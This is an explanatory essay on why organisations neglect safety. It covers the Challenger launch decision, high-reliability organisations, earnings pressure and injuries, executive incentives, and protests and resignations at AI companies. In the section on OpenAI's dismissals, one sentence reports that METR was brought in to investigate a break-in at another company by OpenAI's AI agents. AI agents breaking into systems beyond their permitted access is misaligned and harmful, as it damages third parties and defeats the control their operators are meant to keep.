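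He doubted that safety campaigns could hold back this kind of drift for long, because the pressures causing it never stopped. He preferred to make the limit visible to the people working near it and to let them practise recovering from mistakes.

### The *Challenger* launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process in the best-documented case, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The company Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work.

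Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter-inch thick, sealed every joint between the booster's main segments. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the joint shut. Tests in 1977 showed that the metal bent the other way and widened the gap the rings had to fill. Engineers at Marshall objected to the design, but managers kept it, partly because the second ring was there as a backup.

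In November 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, inspectors found that hot gas had burned 0.053 inches into one of the main rings. The design allowed for no burning. But a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed in a laboratory test, so engineers came to treat the damage as within a safety margin. In 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup, which meant a single failure could destroy the shuttle. The next year it waived its own requirement for a backup.

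The warnings grew more serious in 1985. After a January launch with the joints at 53°F, the coldest so far, engineers found black soot between the two rings, which meant gas had got past the first one. On an April flight, a main ring in a nozzle joint failed and the gas burned into its backup. Marshall responded by formally restricting launches, then waived the restriction for every flight that followed. In July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order".

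Careful people can gradually come to accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones didn't lead to disaster. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) calls this the normalization of deviance. She found that, again and again, a sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers studied it, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Officials then used its safe return as evidence in the next review. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, which let them accept a little more damage each time. She rejected the popular view that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

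On the evening of January 27, forecasters expected temperatures far below those of any earlier launch. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the joints below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it.

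Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers voted to launch, and the engineers below them had no vote. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the new recommendation, so another manager signed it and faxed it from Utah. The NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

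Boisjoly and Lund later told the presidential commission on the accident that the burden of proof had shifted. Normally Thiokol had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly, but that night the engineers felt they had to show that it would fail. They couldn't, because nobody had enough data on cold joints to prove it either way.

The data they did have linked O-ring damage to cold more strongly than was apparent on the call. The commission found that O-rings were damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, all four cold flights would have been among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. The discussion that evening concentrated on flights with damage, one of which had launched at 75°F, so cold didn't stand out as the cause. Hindsight makes the pattern look somewhat clearer,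 because the commission knew what to look for and could choose where to divide warm flights from cold ones.

Waiting for warmer weather still meets the tests for an obvious precaution better than most candidates do. The engineers closest to the joint urged it in advance, and it would have meant a delay. Redesigning the joint earlier would have been much more expensive, and it is harder to say whether that precaution was obvious in 1982.

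Normalization may not always be a mistake, because every complicated machine behaves oddly at times and engineers have to learn which oddities are harmless. But accepting an anomaly is much safer when they understand what causes it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the rings weren't designed to burn, and that nobody could explain why they burned more on some flights than others. The flights that had survived were therefore little evidence that the next one would be safe.

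NASA is a public agency without shareholders, so an organisation doesn't need a profit motive to drift like this. NASA did have a schedule, with 15 flights planned for 1986, and Thiokol was a company negotiating a new contract with NASA, its most important customer. Expert customers can make suppliers more careful, but here NASA was pressing to go ahead. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Foam had come loose on more than 80 percent of the earlier flights with usable pictures, and the investigators drew heavily on Vaughan's work to explain why NASA had stopped worrying about it.

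### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying several of them, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These became known as high-reliability organisations.

Reliability seems hard to achieve on an aircraft carrier, where the crew launches and lands jets close together on a short deck, near fuel and bombs, and many of the sailors are very young and will soon move on. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported that rank matters less when flying gets busy, and that decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can stop a landing. Several people watch each landing and talk constantly,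 so somebody is likely to catch a mistake.

These organisations also treat bad news differently. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, in *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), recount how a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent all airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found it, and commended him at a ceremony the next day. At Thiokol, by contrast, several experienced engineers couldn't get a launch postponed.

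Air traffic controllers can also slow the traffic down. When a storm or a failed radar makes their work harder, they space aircraft farther apart or keep them on the ground. In Rasmussen's terms, they move away from the accident limit. This causes delays, which their employer accepts.

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good organisation could do as much in the most hazardous industries. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and where trouble spreads too quickly for people to step in. Staff need freedom to improvise when problems are unforeseen, but strict central control when problems move fast, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both. The Berkeley researchers replied that carriers came close by switching between them as conditions changed.

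Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of how the American military handled nuclear weapons. He expected the Berkeley view to do well, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. Instead he found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to launch, and pilots had started out in nuclear-armed interceptors before an officer stopped them. Sagan also found that the people involved often hid or played down such incidents, which made them hard to learn from.

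The weapons never went off by accident, so both sides can claim some support from Sagan's history. It's unclear whether other organisations can copy the carriers. La Porte and his colleagues presented their work as a study of how certain organisations operate, not as a recipe. They chose organisations with good records and had no matching group that followed the same practices and failed, so it's hard to tell which practices matter. The organisations they studied also had generous public funding, years of experience with fairly stable technology, and outsiders who watched them closely. Few companies have all of these, and an AI company that changes its main product every few months lacks at least the stable technology.

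David Robinson thinks AI companies should have the layers of backup and slow planning found in nuclear power plants, so that no single human mistake could lead to disaster. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped write the company's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In October 2026 he explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned. He argued that OpenAI's approach of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared no longer worked for more capable AI. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him on the staff he left behind: "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices."

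### Protest and resignation at AI companies

Robinson was one of many insiders who protested in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). The researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September after working at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

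Coxon's account of OpenAI is close to that of leogao, who had guessed a year earlier that the vast majority of people there didn't take the risk of extinction seriously. Coxon's account of Anthropic matches the belief that a rival would do worse. If Coxon is right, telling people more about the danger might change OpenAI's behaviour but would do little at Anthropic, where people already know about it.

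Two people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

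Other insiders describe executives less favourably. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed. They said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees of frontier AI companies thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to a delay in training a recent model.

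Marks and Mills's sources may be talking about different people, since a senior researcher isn't necessarily an executive. Still, it matters whether the people in charge understand the danger. If they don't, better information could help, but if they do and carry on anyway, the explanation has to be their incentives, their beliefs about rivals, or their character.

OpenAI's dismissals that autumn complicate leogao's claim that worried employees were seldom fired. On October 1 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that all three had been posting regularly about AI safety. Korbak said his managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate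 a break-in at another company by OpenAI's AI agents. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it didn't say exactly what the three had done.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages, but the effect on other employees may be the same either way. The three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissal had made people more reluctant to disagree openly. Someone who isn't sure why a colleague lost their job may decide to keep quiet.

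Public protest is a poor measure of how carefully a company behaves, partly because employees quit for many reasons. When Mrinank Sharma, the head of a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril" but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He planned to study poetry (Tech Brew, 2026). Two departures from OpenAI were mainly about issues other than accidents. Zoë Hitzig left the same week as Sharma over advertising in ChatGPT, and Gizmodo linked Caitlin Kalinowski's departure to the company's deal with the Pentagon.

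Resignations aren't new either. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and several other safety researchers followed, as Fortune (2024) reported. A complaint repeated for more than two years by people with different jobs deserves more weight than one angry resignation. Still, both companies employ thousands of people, and those who speak out are not a random sample.

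Employees' silence is just as hard to interpret. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, as Kelsey Piper reported for *Vox*. Even without such an agreement, employees who hold valuable shares have a reason to stay quiet.

Most of the public statements also lack the details needed to judge a particular decision. They are claims that a company is moving too fast or taking too little care, and they rarely include a
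precaution, its cost and the manager who turned it down. Boisjoly's memo included most of these details, and investigators could compare it with test results and with what everyone said the night before the launch. The equivalent records at AI companies are mostly internal, and few become public unless an employee leaks them or a court or regulator demands them.

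## Do companies neglect harms that lie in the future?

A company that cuts its safety budget saves money within months, while the accident that the money would have prevented may be years away, under a different chief executive. Critics say this makes companies myopic, meaning that they give future costs and benefits less weight than their own long-run interest warrants. A myopic company would skip even precautions that pay for themselves. Lawsuits would also deter it less, because companies usually pay damages long after the decision that led to them.

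### Myopia, discounting and other people's losses

Suppose a chemical plant can install a better pressure-relief system for $10 million. The system lasts ten years and lowers the chance of a $1 billion explosion by 0.2 percentage points each year, an expected saving of $2 million a year. The company's decision to buy it depends on how it values those future savings.

| What the company counts | Value today | Does it buy? |
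|---|---|---|
| Ten years of savings, discounted at 10 percent a year | $12.3 million | Yes |
| Ten years of savings, discounted at 20 percent a year | $8.4 million | No |
| Ten years at 10 percent, with half the harm falling on other people | $6.1 million | No |
| Two years of savings, discounted at 10 percent a year | $3.5 million | No |

Only the company that ignores everything beyond two years is myopic. If its capital costs 10 percent a year, it loses $2.3 million by refusing the precaution. A company whose lenders and shareholders demand 20 percent is acting in its own financial interest when it spends the money elsewhere. A company that ignores its neighbours' losses may still be planning carefully for the next decade. Making it pay for those losses would change its decision, but would do little to change the decision of a company that ignores losses that far in the future.

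These cases are hard to tell apart because outsiders usually see only the refusal. Surveys cited in *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* found that companies demand higher returns from new projects than their capital costs them. A company that paid 10 percent for capital but demanded 16 percent would turn down the relief system. That could be myopia, or managers may demand a high return because they expect their staff to exaggerate what a project will earn.

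### How investors can trap managers

Many economists doubted that managers who cared about their share price could be myopic. A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, so cutting a good investment ought to lower its price. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that this reasoning can fail even when investors are perfectly rational. His model works like this:

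1. Investors can't observe a company's long-run prospects, so they use this year's earnings to forecast later ones.
2. Managers care about today's share price as well as later profits, perhaps because they will sell some of their shares, fear a takeover or need to issue new stock.
3. Managers can raise this year's earnings by cutting investments that investors can't distinguish from ordinary running costs. The company loses more than it gained the following year.
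4. Investors expect this, and mark down the reported earnings accordingly.
5. A manager who refuses to make the cuts gets marked down anyway, and the company looks worse than it is. So managers make the cuts.

Nobody is fooled, but the company is worse off than if managers had left the investments alone and investors had trusted them to. Stein compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

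The size of the distortion depends on three numbers. Let r be the yearly return that shareholders require, π the fraction of their shares that managers sell each year, and α the amount by which an extra dollar of earnings raises investors' forecast for every later year. Managers keep cutting until the last extra dollar they report this year costs the company k dollars next year, where

k = (1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r).

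If managers sell none of their shares, k is 1 + r, which is best for the company. If r is 10 percent, α is 0.2 and managers sell 10 percent of their shares, k is about 1.47. Managers would then reject an unseen investment that returns 40 percent in a year, although any investment returning more than 10 percent would be worth making.

The trap applies only to spending that investors can't see. They can easily check whether a company has built a new factory, but checking whether it has trained the workers there is much harder. Much safety spending goes to training, supervision, maintenance and staff time, and companies generally don't track the total, as *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) points out. The benefits are just as hard to see, because a rare accident probably won't happen for years even if a manager skips the precaution against it.

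This also makes myopia hard to detect in company accounts, as Stein warned, because managers are least likely to cut the investments that accounts record best. Researchers have had to ask managers directly or look for its consequences.

### What finance executives admit to

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed 20 more at length. They asked what a company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it looked likely to miss its earnings target. About 80 percent said it might cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said it might delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value. Asked separately how much value they would give up to avoid uneven earnings, 52 percent said a small amount, 24 percent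 a moderate amount and 2 percent a large amount.

Executives in the survey also considered a hypothetical company with a 12 percent cost of capital that finds a project returning 16 percent at no unusual risk. On average, they put the chance that the company would go ahead at 80 percent if the project would leave earnings exactly at the analysts' forecast, and at 59 percent if it would push earnings ten cents a share below the forecast.

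Executives became less willing to go ahead once the company was sure to miss the forecast. With earnings already 50 cents short, the average chance that they would go ahead was 52 percent. If only the forecast mattered to them, they should have become more willing again, so some of them may dislike lowering earnings in a bad quarter.

These are answers about hypothetical cases from the 10.4 percent of executives who responded, and none of the questions was about safety. The closest topic was maintenance, which was grouped with research and advertising in a single answer option. Still, people don't usually exaggerate how willing they are to damage their own company. One executive said of the pressure, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Executives said that reputation and the share price mattered more to them than bonuses.

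### Injuries in companies that just meet their targets

If managers cut safety to reach an earnings target, more workers should get hurt in companies that only just reach it. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested this with more than 35,000 yearly injury records from 868 companies, which American workplaces sent to the federal safety regulator between 2002 and 2011. They compared companies that met analysts' forecasts or beat them by at most two cents a share with all the others.

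At companies that just met earnings expectations, the typical workplace reported injuries to about one worker in 24, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12 percent in their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Injuries at these companies also rose with output per worker and with cuts to discretionary spending, which usually includes safety costs.

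The comparison rules out the possibility that bad management simply caused both injuries and poor earnings. If it had, the companies that missed their forecasts should have had the most injuries, and they didn't. But Caskey and Ozel couldn't assign companies to earnings pressure at random. A rush of orders might tire workers and also lift earnings just past the forecast, even if no manager was trying to meet it. The injury records also don't show that the companies acted against their own long-run interest, since some of the extra output may have been worth its cost to them.

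The pattern was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries added more to a company's insurance costs, and among companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. We would expect this if managers neglect injuries mainly when injuries cost the company little in the near term.

Later researchers have mostly applied the same method to other harms instead of repeating the injury study. UCLA Anderson Review describes two studies of American companies that were close to their earnings targets. One found that their toxic releases were 15 percent higher, and the other that they were nearly 14 percent more likely to underpay workers illegally. A 2023 study examined a different pressure and found 10 percent more injuries at companies under attack from short sellers, who profit when the share price falls.

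### Injuries when money is short

Cohn and Wardlaw used American injury records from 2002 to 2009 to study companies short of money. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, injuries were about 5.6 percent higher the next year. Injuries were linked to earlier debt but not to current or later debt, which makes it less likely that accidents were causing the borrowing.

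For stronger evidence, they used three events that changed how much cash some companies had without any obvious connection to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. They compared workplaces of the affected companies with similar workplaces elsewhere. Injuries tended to fall when companies gained cash and rise when they lost it, especially in companies with heavy debts. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. Some hidden difference between companies could explain one of these results, but to explain all three, it would have to work the same way in three unrelated events.

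In *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, Cohn and Deryugina (2018) found the same pattern for pollution. Companies had more spills when their cash flow was low that year or earlier, and two further natural experiments supported this finding.

There is a fairly good case that lack of money makes companies less safe, but that isn't the same as myopia. A company that can't borrow and may not survive the year can sensibly put off a precaution that would take ten years to pay for itself. The delay still endangers people, and more cash might help prevent that, but teaching managers to think further ahead would not.

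Having more money doesn't guarantee safety either. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied American metal mines as world prices rose and fell. Higher prices gave mines more money for safety, but also made every hour of lost production more expensive. Injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially. When mines received extra cash without a rise in metal prices, injuries fell. A boom can therefore make companies less careful if it raises the cost of stopping work to fix something.

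### If companies are so short-sighted, why are they doing so well?

In 2018 the University of Chicago economist Steven Kaplan pointed out that critics had been accusing American companies of short-termism since around 1980. If the critics had been right, underinvestment should have caused profits to fall by then. Instead, profits were close to record highs as a share of the economy, and share prices were high relative to current earnings, which would be unlikely if investors cared only about the next quarter.

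Short shareholding periods don't prove that companies neglect the future, because a shareholder who plans to sell next month can still profit from a ten-year investment. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that the share price can rise as soon as other investors recognise the investment's value. Investors also fund young companies through years of losses. According to press reports, OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, and in March 2025 it announced $40 billion of new funding.

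Stein had already addressed start-ups. Investors can learn little from the current earnings of a company whose main product doesn't exist yet, so α is close to zero and managers gain little by inflating those earnings. He reported a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Investors' patience with a start-up's losses therefore isn't evidence that they would be patient with an established company's spending on safety.

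Kaplan's objection is strong against the claim that myopia has crippled companies in general, but much weaker against the claim that they underspend on safety. The chemical company in the example loses $2.3 million by refusing the relief system, too little to show up in national profit figures, and those figures wouldn't include any harm to its neighbours. The executives in the 2005 survey mostly admitted to small sacrifices, which could be common without much affecting profits over 40 years.

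### Do private companies look further ahead?

A company that isn't listed on a stock exchange has no quarterly forecasts to meet, so it should face less of this pressure. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) tested this with 4,257 American coal mines, some of which passed between listed and unlisted owners. The study followed the same mines through the change, so differences in geology couldn't explain its findings.

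Mines produced 13.2 percent more coal per hour of work when listed companies owned them. Citations for hazards that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57 percent, and deaths rose about fourfold relative to the average for all the mines. The most obviously dangerous violations showed no such increase. Managers seem to have taken more of the risks that would probably not have consequences for them. The whole effect came from years when coal prices were falling, when a manager at a listed company would find it hardest to convince shareholders that poor results were bad luck.

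Private owners may have had other reasons for caution. The difference between listed and private mines appeared only at mines close to the company's headquarters, where private owners were more likely to know the miners. When the regulator moved its inspectors farther away, violations rose at listed mines but not at private ones.

Buyouts provide similar evidence from other industries. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injury rates fell by 11 to 15 percent after investment firms took listed companies private. Buyouts usually add debt, which should have raised injury rates. The fall was larger at companies that many analysts had followed, as we would expect if they had been under pressure from the stock market. But Cohn and colleagues called any conclusion about longer horizons speculative, and executives they interviewed also credited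 closer monitoring by the new owners.

Other studies suggest the opposite. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) found fewer injuries in listed companies than in comparable private ones, though the gap in the raw averages was fairly small (7.9 and 8.4 per 100 employees). The paper attributes the difference to reporters and regulators, who watch listed companies more closely. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found that companies with more analysts had fewer injuries, although the pressure that Caskey and Ozel studied comes from analysts' forecasts.

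A stock market listing probably brings a company both more pressure for quick profits and more scrutiny. Federal inspectors already visit every coal mine, so a listing may put more pressure on a coal company without much more scrutiny. The added scrutiny may matter more in industries where nobody looks closely at private companies.

Founder control should reduce pressure from shareholders. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold most of the votes in their companies, so they needn't fear a takeover after a bad quarter. In Stein's terms, that lowers π. But founder control also leaves shareholders with little power to correct a founder who is careless for reasons other than shareholder pressure.

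### How far ahead can AI companies look?

An AI company that is losing money has to keep persuading investors to fund it. Investors can't judge it by its profits, so they are likely to look at revenue growth, new users, test scores and release dates. Stein's argument applies to these measures too, if managers can improve them by cutting something investors don't see. Managers might cut weeks of safety testing before a release, security work or monitoring of models used inside the company.

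Timing matters especially when a company needs cash. Suppose an AI company is worth $125 billion and must raise $10 billion this month. It could release a new model now, or spend two more months testing it. If it waits, investors underestimate its progress and value it at $100 billion. The company then has to sell them 9.1 percent of its shares instead of 7.4 percent, and its existing owners lose about $2.3 billion. Investors may correct their mistake when the model comes out, but the owners don't get the extra shares back. A company with two years' cash in the bank could wait without this loss.

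Fundraising can also encourage precautions, because a scandal just before a deal would be expensive. This incentive is much stronger for failures that would become public within months than for those that would come later.

Share sales also shorten horizons, because people who sell have less to lose from whatever happens afterwards. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Even if α is zero, so that investors learn nothing from reported earnings, Stein's formula gives k = (1 + r) / (1 − π). With r at 10 percent, managers who sell 30 percent of their shares would accept a cost to the company of $1.57 next year for every dollar gained now. But employees who have already sold their shares can better afford to object or resign.

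The investors themselves may be poor judges of danger. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists overconfidence and the "winner's curse" among the reasons AI companies may do too little to prevent catastrophes. When several investors bid for a stake, the most optimistic one tends to pay the most, so companies get much of their money from people who underestimate the risks. Trout works for a company that insures AI and argues for an insurance requirement.

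None of this is evidence that AI companies have cut safety work to please investors. Testing that would require something like the factory records Caskey and Ozel used, but AI companies don't publish quarterly safety spending.

Myopia may also explain less about AI than about older industries, because many insiders don't think the worst dangers are far off. Hubinger put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more. If that minimum is spread evenly over a decade, the risk in the next two years is about 2 percent, which would alarm even someone who looked no further ahead. Short horizons are a greater threat to safety research that may take five years to produce anything useful, since a company can postpone it at every funding round without outsiders noticing.

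## How much depends on who leads the company?

Companies that face the same investors and inspectors can still have very different safety records, and people often attribute the difference to their leaders. Critics who blame leaders tend to conflate three claims: that ruthless people rise to the top, that boards pay ordinary people to take risks, and that the people most optimistic about a danger are the ones who go ahead. These claims call for different remedies. A company can screen out ruthless candidates or rewrite a pay contract, but neither would do much to stop an honest leader from underestimating a risk.

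### Are leaders unusually ruthless?

Psychologists treat psychopathy as a set of traits, including a lack of empathy and remorse, that people have to different degrees. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 sets of data from research on psychopathy and leadership, according to Medical News Today. People with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less likely to be good at it.

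Researchers usually call a correlation of about 0.1 weak. If half of a large group became leaders, that correlation would mean about 55 percent of the more psychopathic half became leaders, compared with 45 percent of the less psychopathic half. Stricter selection would increase the difference. If only one person in a thousand reached the top, and psychopathic traits followed a bell curve, the most psychopathic 1 percent of people would hold about 2.3 percent of the top jobs.

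Popular estimates are much higher. The claim that one in five chief executives is a psychopath comes from 2016 research by Nathan Brooks and colleagues on 261 supply-chain professionals. Another common figure, 4 percent, comes from a 2010 study by Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare. They assessed 203 people whose employers had chosen them for management training, so the figure is based on about eight people. Neither group was a sample of chief executives.

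Landay and her co-authors wrote in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath. They worried more that companies fail to screen out the few who are, at least among men. Ruthlessness doesn't seem to make people better at their jobs. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012) pooled 245 samples with almost 44,000 people and linked psychopathy to poorer work.

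None of this research measured accidents. A few ruthless leaders could still do great harm, but they are probably too rare to explain why so many companies skip precautions.

### Paying leaders to take risks

A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a price fixed today. If the share price rises, the executive keeps the difference, and if it falls, the option is worthless but costs nothing. Gilroy (2015) explains in *Throwing caution to the wind* that boards grant options partly because they expect chief executives to be too cautious. An executive can lose their job and reputation if a venture fails, while shareholders can spread their money over many companies.

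Stock options can easily overcorrect. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and its chief executive must choose between two plans. The careful plan will raise the price to $110. The risky plan has an even chance of raising it to $140 or lowering it to $60.

| | Careful plan | Risky plan, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one share | $110 | $100 |
| Value of one option to buy at $100 | $10 | $20 |

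Shareholders should want the careful plan, but an executive paid in options would expect to earn twice as much from the risky one, because only the shareholders bear the loss if it fails.

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, tested whether paying chief executives in stock options affects product safety. According to Public Citizen, they studied companies in two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely, and averaged the share of the chief executive's pay that came from options over two years. Companies that paid a larger share in options were more likely to recall a product afterwards, and had more recalls. A blog post titled *Stock options* (2016) reports that raising options from 25 to 75 percent of pay was associated with a 35 percent higher probability of a recall. If that is a relative increase, a 10 percent chance would become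 13.5 percent.

The effect was weaker among founders and longer-serving chief executives. Their reputations may depend more on the company, or pay may influence them less.

The study can't show that options caused the recalls. Boards may offer more options when they want a company to rush out new products, which might have had more faults whoever was in charge. Recalls also don't include faults that companies keep quiet about. Wowak and colleagues didn't test restricted stock, which executives can't sell for some years and loses value when a gamble fails. In the example above, an executive paid in shares would choose the careful plan.

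### Why the optimists go ahead

Even leaders who are neither greedy nor ruthless can collectively take too much risk. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can start a project that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgment, the project goes ahead more often than it should, because one overly optimistic person is enough to start it. Schubert (2022) gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions.

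Suppose five people are each thinking of founding a company to build a dangerous technology. They agree that this is worth doing only if the risk of disaster is below 5 percent. The true risk is 10 percent, so nobody should do it. All five have equally good information, but their estimates differ by chance, following a bell curve centred on 10 percent with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

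1. Any one founder has about an 11 percent chance of arriving at an estimate below 5 percent.
2. The chance that all five stay above it is 0.894⁵, or about 57 percent.
3. So the chance that at least one of them starts the company is about 43 percent. With 20 possible founders it would be 89 percent.

The founder who goes ahead is sincere and no worse informed than the others, but the lowest of five such estimates is on average 4.7 points too low. Someone who estimates 4 percent and knows that four equally informed people have declined should therefore raise their estimate to nearly 9 percent and decline as well.

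The five could also vote. If the company needed at least three votes to go ahead, it would do so only about 1 percent of the time. If everyone had a veto, though, the most pessimistic person could block a project worth doing.

The example exaggerates the effect if the founders' mistakes overlap, as they would if everyone had read the same papers. Deferring to a group also has drawbacks. An essay titled *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle. A good deal of progress has come from people who ignored what everyone else thought.

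For AI companies, the argument implies that founders will be more optimistic than other people who know as much as they do, but it leaves open what they will be optimistic about. Dario Amodei of Anthropic doesn't seem to think the technology is safe, given his own estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A founder like him may instead be unusually confident that his own company can reduce the danger, perhaps by doing better than a rival would. Another volunteer who replaced such a founder would probably share that confidence.

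### Massey Energy and Alcoa

Two American industrial companies show how much leaders can differ on safety. Don Blankenship ran the coal company Massey Energy from 2000 to 2010. In a 2005 memo, he told his mine superintendents to ignore requests to do anything other than "run coal", such as building overcasts, which are part of a mine's ventilation. A week later he wrote in another memo that nobody should think he considered safety secondary.

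On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, making it the deadliest American coal mine disaster in 40 years. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration concluded that a cutting machine with worn bits and faulty water sprays had ignited a small amount of methane. The flame then set off coal dust through much of the mine. Mines prevent this by spreading crushed limestone over the dust. The precaution is cheap, the law requires it, and the industry has known about it for about a century, but Massey had neglected it. Investigators also found that managers had recorded hazards in an internal book but left them out of the official one, and that staff warned people underground when inspectors arrived.

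At Blankenship's trial, jurors heard that he received production reports from the mine every half hour. They also heard a recorded phone call in which he wondered whether, without the regulator, "we'd blow ourselves up". In December 2015 they convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of more serious charges of misleading investors and regulators. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison and a $250,000 fine.

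The jury didn't decide what caused the explosion. Blankenship has always said he is innocent, and blames the explosion on a sudden inflow of natural gas and on ventilation changes that the regulator had demanded. The Justice Department later found that prosecutors had failed to give his lawyers some documents, but the courts let the conviction stand.

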